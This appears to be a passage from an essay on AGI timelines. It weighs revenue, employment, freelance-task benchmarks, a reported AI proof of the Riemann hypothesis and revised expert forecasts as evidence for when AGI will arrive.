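Patel's version of the sceptical case is that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results largely support this, except on revenue. Customers paid for AI sooner than even a very bullish group had expected, which is good evidence that AI is useful but doesn't show that it can do whole jobs. Revenue of a hundred billion dollars a year would be less than 1% of what American employers pay in wages.

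The lack of an effect on employment is weaker evidence that AGI will arrive late than it seems. Mayland compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because regulation, manufacturing and habit slow their use. He may well be right, and most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, not whether anyone has adopted it. A system could therefore meet such a definition years before employment changed much.

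Tests on real work provide more direct evidence, and the results are mixed. AI has improved rapidly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but no model that Epoch tested met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Mathematics is a poor guide to progress toward artificial general intelligence because its results are easy to check. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the beginning of superintelligence. Yudkowsky described the hypothesis as the one result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Williams thinks the proof could be the beginning of superintelligence, but that AI could also solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

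In spring 2026, the LEAP experts expected an eight-hour time horizon in about four years and AGI in about 24 years, in 2050. If the eight-hour horizon has in fact arrived after six months, the smallest natural revision is to move AGI three and a half years earlier, to 2046 or 2047. That assumes nothing else AGI needs will come early, which looks too cautious given the results on freelance projects. Shortening the whole wait in the same proportion would give 2029, but that assumes everything AGI needs will arrive in an eighth of the expected time, and Epoch's results are a good reason to doubt it.
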